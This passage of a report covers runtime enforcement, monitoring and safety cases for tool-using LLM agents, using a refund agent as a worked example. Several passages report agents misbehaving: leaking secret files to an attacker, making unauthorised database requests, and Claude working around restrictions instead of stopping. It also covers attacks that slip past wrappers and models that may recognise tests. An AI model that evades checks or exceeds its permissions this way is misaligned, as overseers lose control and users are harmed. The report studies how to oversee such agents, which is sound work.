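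Not all the checks were useful. Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked calls with the correct solutions and found that the cancellation check was right in all 161 cases, but the baggage check was right in only 2 of 42. They had also tested a fifth check, and removing any of the five except the cancellation check raised the success rate.

The agent did not always find the right action after a check blocked a wrong one. On one task, it repeatedly met the same refusal and failed all five times. Even with the checks, 58% of runs failed. If a check crashes, this system lets the call through, whereas Mondl and colleagues' system blocks it. Blocking is safer for irreversible actions such as payments.

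Reddy and colleagues also looked for places where the checks would not help. In the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the tools already reject many forbidden requests. The success rate on eight of these tasks was 62.5% without the added checks and 57.8% with them. This difference could be due to chance, but a programming error in the checks had also blocked some valid retries. On a general benchmark of tool use, the one check they added never blocked anything.

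Palumbo and colleagues found a similar pattern with three stronger models. FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The effect also varied by model. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

These results support adding checks where the tools accept forbidden requests. They are weaker evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere, because both studies found most of it in one set of 50 airline tasks. Reddy and colleagues wrote their checks from the airline's rules and tested them on the same tasks. They did not test whether repeating those rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. The refusal messages may also explain part of the improvement, since they tell the agent what it did wrong.

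### What existing benchmarks fail to record

Many rules depend on earlier events, such as whether someone approved a payment, so testing them on recorded runs requires records of those events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) found that three public benchmarks rarely record approvals and never record when events happened.

They applied five general rules to recorded runs, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of ordinary runs. The AgentDojo logs contained no approvals, so every payment looked unapproved and the rules only identified risky types of action. In the banking tasks, where ordinary work also involves payments, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs.

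Missing log data can make a good rule look bad. If a retailer required a manager's approval for refunds above £200 and tested the rule on logs that didn't record approvals, the rule would block every large refund. A low rate of wrongful blocks would also be uninformative if the logs contained no large refunds. A rule such as "the approval must be less than 24 hours old" can't be tested on logs that don't record when approvals were given.

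Kekatos and colleagues propose a standard 12-field record for future benchmarks. They found that attackers can falsify the recorded source of data, and that linking each value to the lookup that produced it stopped the attack they tested. The retailer can start with its own logs, recording who approved what and when, and which database entry each amount and address came from.

### The case for enforcement outside the model

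*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats the programs it runs. Software around the model would enforce the rules whether a prohibited action came from an attack, a mistake or the model's own aims. The paper supports this with 11 real attacks on agents, which it traces to failures to follow established security principles, such as giving a program only the access it needs.

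The experiments with FORGE show that an instruction alone can achieve little. In one, an agent whose prompt told it not to leak data still sent secret files to an attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent none. In another, a system of agents researching drug side effects made 40 unauthorised database requests in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, and gave the right answer every time in both conditions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that in most of the cases examined, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

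The main objection is that rules are incomplete and that a wrapper cannot check effects it does not observe. Good evidence supports both points. The earlier team on MedAgentBench coded only 23 of its 88 rules, and more than a fifth of the runs in the Tether study required a judgment about content. On AgentDojo, the few attacks that still had an effect under FORGE worked through the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check.

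This objection limits what a wrapper can be trusted to do, but it doesn't justify relying on instructions for a rule that code can enforce. An instruction to respect the refund cap is no more complete than a program that adds up the refunds, and the agent may ignore the instruction. The harm comes when a retailer overestimates what the wrapper covers and stops testing the rest. For each rule, the retailer should therefore list the actions the wrapper blocks and those that still depend on the agent, a judge or staff.

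Where possible, the retailer should also build the rule into the tool itself, as Reddy and colleagues suggest. If the payment service enforces the refund cap, the same check also covers refunds issued by staff or another agent.

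## A worked pass decision for one agent

The refund agent needs different evidence for different rules. The retailer uses a wrapper to enforce the refund cap (Rule A) and the notice of complaint rights (Rule C), since a short program is enough for both. If the agent may write to people outside the company, Rule B also needs a judge and a statistical test.

### Testing the wrapper for Rules A and C

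Because the wrapper's code is deterministic, one test of each situation is usually enough. To test a £100 cap, an engineer tries a refund that brings the day's total to exactly £100, one that takes it a penny over, a retry after a timeout, and refunds on either side of midnight. To test the notice requirement, the engineer tries to close a case before sending the notice, after sending it, and by merging the case with another. Simultaneous refund requests are an exception because the result can depend on timing. The engineer should repeat that test many times and check that the code locks the total while it evaluates each refund.

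Passing these tests shows that the code works. The wrapper's guarantee also rests on conditions outside the code, and each needs its own evidence:

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every payment and closure goes through the wrapper | A list of the agent's tools and passwords, and failed attempts to pay or close a case without the wrapper |
| The agent cannot change the wrapper or its records | A review of access rights |
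| The records are accurate and current | A daily comparison with the payment provider's totals |
| The code matches what the manager meant | Written decisions on words such as "customer" and "day", and test cases from someone who has not seen the code |
| The notice reaches the customer | Delivery records, with staff following up messages that bounce |

If the daily comparison finds even one payment over the cap, one of these conditions has failed, and the retailer should stop the agent's refunds until it knows which.

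### Combining two tests for Rule B

Suppose the retailer lets the agent email outsiders such as couriers, and a judge in the wrapper blocks any email that would give them personal data. The retailer can test the agent and the judge separately and multiply the two rates:

- **Agent test.** The agent handles 299 cases drawn at random from the real mix, without the judge. A dummy mail server keeps the emails inside the company, and people read every email to an unapproved address. If none breaks Rule B, the agent's violation rate p is at most 1%, at 95% confidence.
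- **Judge test.** The judge scores 59 emails that are known to break Rule B. If it blocks them all, its miss rate β is at most 5%, at 95% confidence.

The violation rate with the wrapper on is then

p × β ≤ 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 0.05%, which means up to 500 expected disclosures in a million cases. Each test has at most a 5% chance of producing a bound that is too low, so both bounds hold with at least 90% confidence.

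Testing the wrapped agent directly against the same limit takes about 5,990 clean runs at 95% confidence, or 4,605 at 90%. The combined plan needs 299 runs and 59 emails.

The 90% figure is cautious. The wrapped rate can exceed 0.05% only if p is above 1% or β is above 5%, and an agent or judge that poor passes its own test at most 5% of the time. If the two tests are independent, the chance of passing both with a wrapped rate above 0.05% is at most about 0.24%. The retailer could use this slack to claim a limit below 0.05%, but the assumptions behind the formula are a bigger worry here than chance.

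Halving the bound takes either 299 more clean runs or 60 more known violations, so the judge test is often easier to extend. The test also needs some harmless emails, because a judge that blocked everything would catch all 59 violations.

### Assumptions behind the smaller test

The formula works only if the known violations resemble those the agent would propose. A clean agent test makes this harder, because it gives the retailer no violations by the agent itself. The 59 emails have to come from staff mistakes, earlier versions of the agent or invented examples. OpenAI, by contrast, evaluated a monitor for its internal agents by replaying situations in which a model had already misbehaved. Suppose all 59 of the retailer's examples copy an outsider into an email, but half of the agent's own disclosures are in attachments that the judge cannot read. The judge's miss rate could then be 52.5%,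 and the limit on yearly disclosures would rise from 500 to 5,250.

The formula also assumes that the agent makes one attempt per run. If it makes five independent attempts, a 5% miss rate becomes 22.6%, and the limit rises to about 2,260 disclosures a year.

Finally, the formula assumes that a block doesn't change what the agent proposes next. Suppose the judge wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless emails to couriers in a year, and after one block in ten, the agent instead pastes the customer's whole order into the courier's web form. That adds 100 disclosures. Neither test could have found them, because one ran the agent without blocking it and the other didn't involve the agent.

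The 5,990-run test avoids all three assumptions because it measures what gets out, but people or a different judge must score it, since the wrapper's own judge would probably miss the same emails again. It takes less work to pick cases where the judge blocks something and read what the agent does next. This check can show that an assumption is wrong, but it cannot establish a limit of 0.05%.

### Whether 500 disclosures are acceptable

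The 500 is an upper limit, and the agent may disclose nothing all year. Whether the limit is good enough depends on which of the three kinds of demand Rule B makes.

If Rule B is a ban, a single disclosure breaks it, so the evidence falls far short. Even if the rule allowed one expected disclosure a year, the 299 clean runs would be enough only with a miss rate of at most 0.01%. Showing that rate would require catching all of 29,956 known violations.

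If the requirement is a process, such as checking every outgoing email before it is sent, the auditor would want logs showing that the judge ran each time. The number of disclosures would not be enough to decide whether the agent passes. The auditor would also question the design, because a check that may miss one disclosure in 20 is weak protection against an irreversible error.

If the requirement is a threshold, the agent passes at any limit of 0.05% or higher, provided the manager set the limit before the test. At a limit of 0.01%, the result would be undecided because the tests are too small to show whether the agent meets it.

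Rule B forbids disclosure outright, so the retailer should not rely on the judge. It can have the email tool block every email to an unapproved address and send the draft to staff. If the agent writes 10,000 such emails a year, staff would read about 27 a day, and the judge could still mark the suspicious ones for them. The retailer would test the address check as it tests the rest of the wrapper, and an auditor would sample the staff's decisions.

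### The pass statement

A retailer whose manager had set a threshold of 0.05% could record the result like this:

> Refund agent 14, with email judge 3, passed its Rule B test on 5 December 2026. Before testing, the head of customer service set a limit of one disclosure in 2,000 cases (0.05%). The agent broke the rule in none of 299 runs without the judge, and the judge missed none of 59 known violations. These results support the limit with at least 90% confidence, assuming that the known violations are realistic, that the agent makes one attempt per case, and that blocks do not change its later proposals. The pass covers refund cases in English without attachments, in the mix that customers brought from September to November 2026. It does not cover messages written to trick the agent. The pass expires on 31 March 2027, or sooner if the model, instructions, tools, judge or blocking threshold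 changes, or if monitoring detects a disclosure or a new type of case.

The version numbers have to identify the exact model and settings, not an alias. The manager has to set the expiry date by judgment, considering how quickly the mix of cases changes and how soon monitoring would reveal a problem. Staff also have to handle the cases outside the scope, such as those with attachments, or the statement will not describe the work the agent does.

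For an agent that cannot email unapproved addresses, the statement would give the wrapper's conditions and the date each was last checked, instead of the limit and the confidence level.

### Safety cases

If the retailer files one statement per rule, it has a list of passes, but customers can still be harmed in ways that don't break Rule A, B or C. For example, the agent might promise a refund that the cap then blocks, or the wrapper might keep a case open because it rejects the customer's new email address.

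A safety case covers the whole system. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Engineers usually list the hazards first and then argue that the measures against each are sufficient, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out. For disclosure by the refund agent, the argument could run:

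1. **Claim:** the agent will not send personal data to an unapproved recipient.
2. **Argument:** the agent can send text to outsiders only through the email tool, which rejects unapproved addresses.
3. **Evidence:** the list of the agent's tools, the review of access rights, and the tests of the address check.
4. **Remaining doubt:** someone may have approved an address by mistake.

A list of passes contains evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Feakins and colleagues find the same gap in one published safety case for AI, which gives only evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

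Developers of the most capable models have begun to adopt the approach. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as a goal, because the way new abilities emerge makes such cases hard to write as rigorously as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and again before public release.

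### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It divides the case for low risk into eight claims, some with several parts, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could occur. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

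Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

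A single pass or fail would have hidden this disagreement about the reasons, and the reasons affect how long the conclusion holds. An argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same. Similarly, if the refund agent had disclosed nothing only because it could not open customer files, its record would be little evidence of how a version that could open them would behave.

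The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions.

### The objection about selective evidence

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to release the system, and it chooses which evidence to include. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment and argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

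METR's reviews give this objection some support. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its August report, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that its summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with that report's conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not check it.

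Feakins and colleagues reply that paper safety is a misuse of the method. In established practice, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and update it until the system retires, so evidence about risk can change the design. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of many earlier engineering decisions, not just because they did not crash in tests. On this view, a good safety case already provides the evidence Greenblatt demands.

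A company that starts early can still leave out bad results, so the reply also needs outsiders who can see what the company omitted. METR, which had much greater access to Anthropic's data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. OpenAI has begun to bring in assessors from METR and three other organisations, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results.

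A list of passes can be just as selective as a safety case, since a retailer can leave out the tests its agent failed. A safety case at least gives an outsider specific claims to challenge. The retailer should give its auditor the results of every trial, including abandoned and repeated tests, and let the auditor write some of the 59 violations for the judge test.
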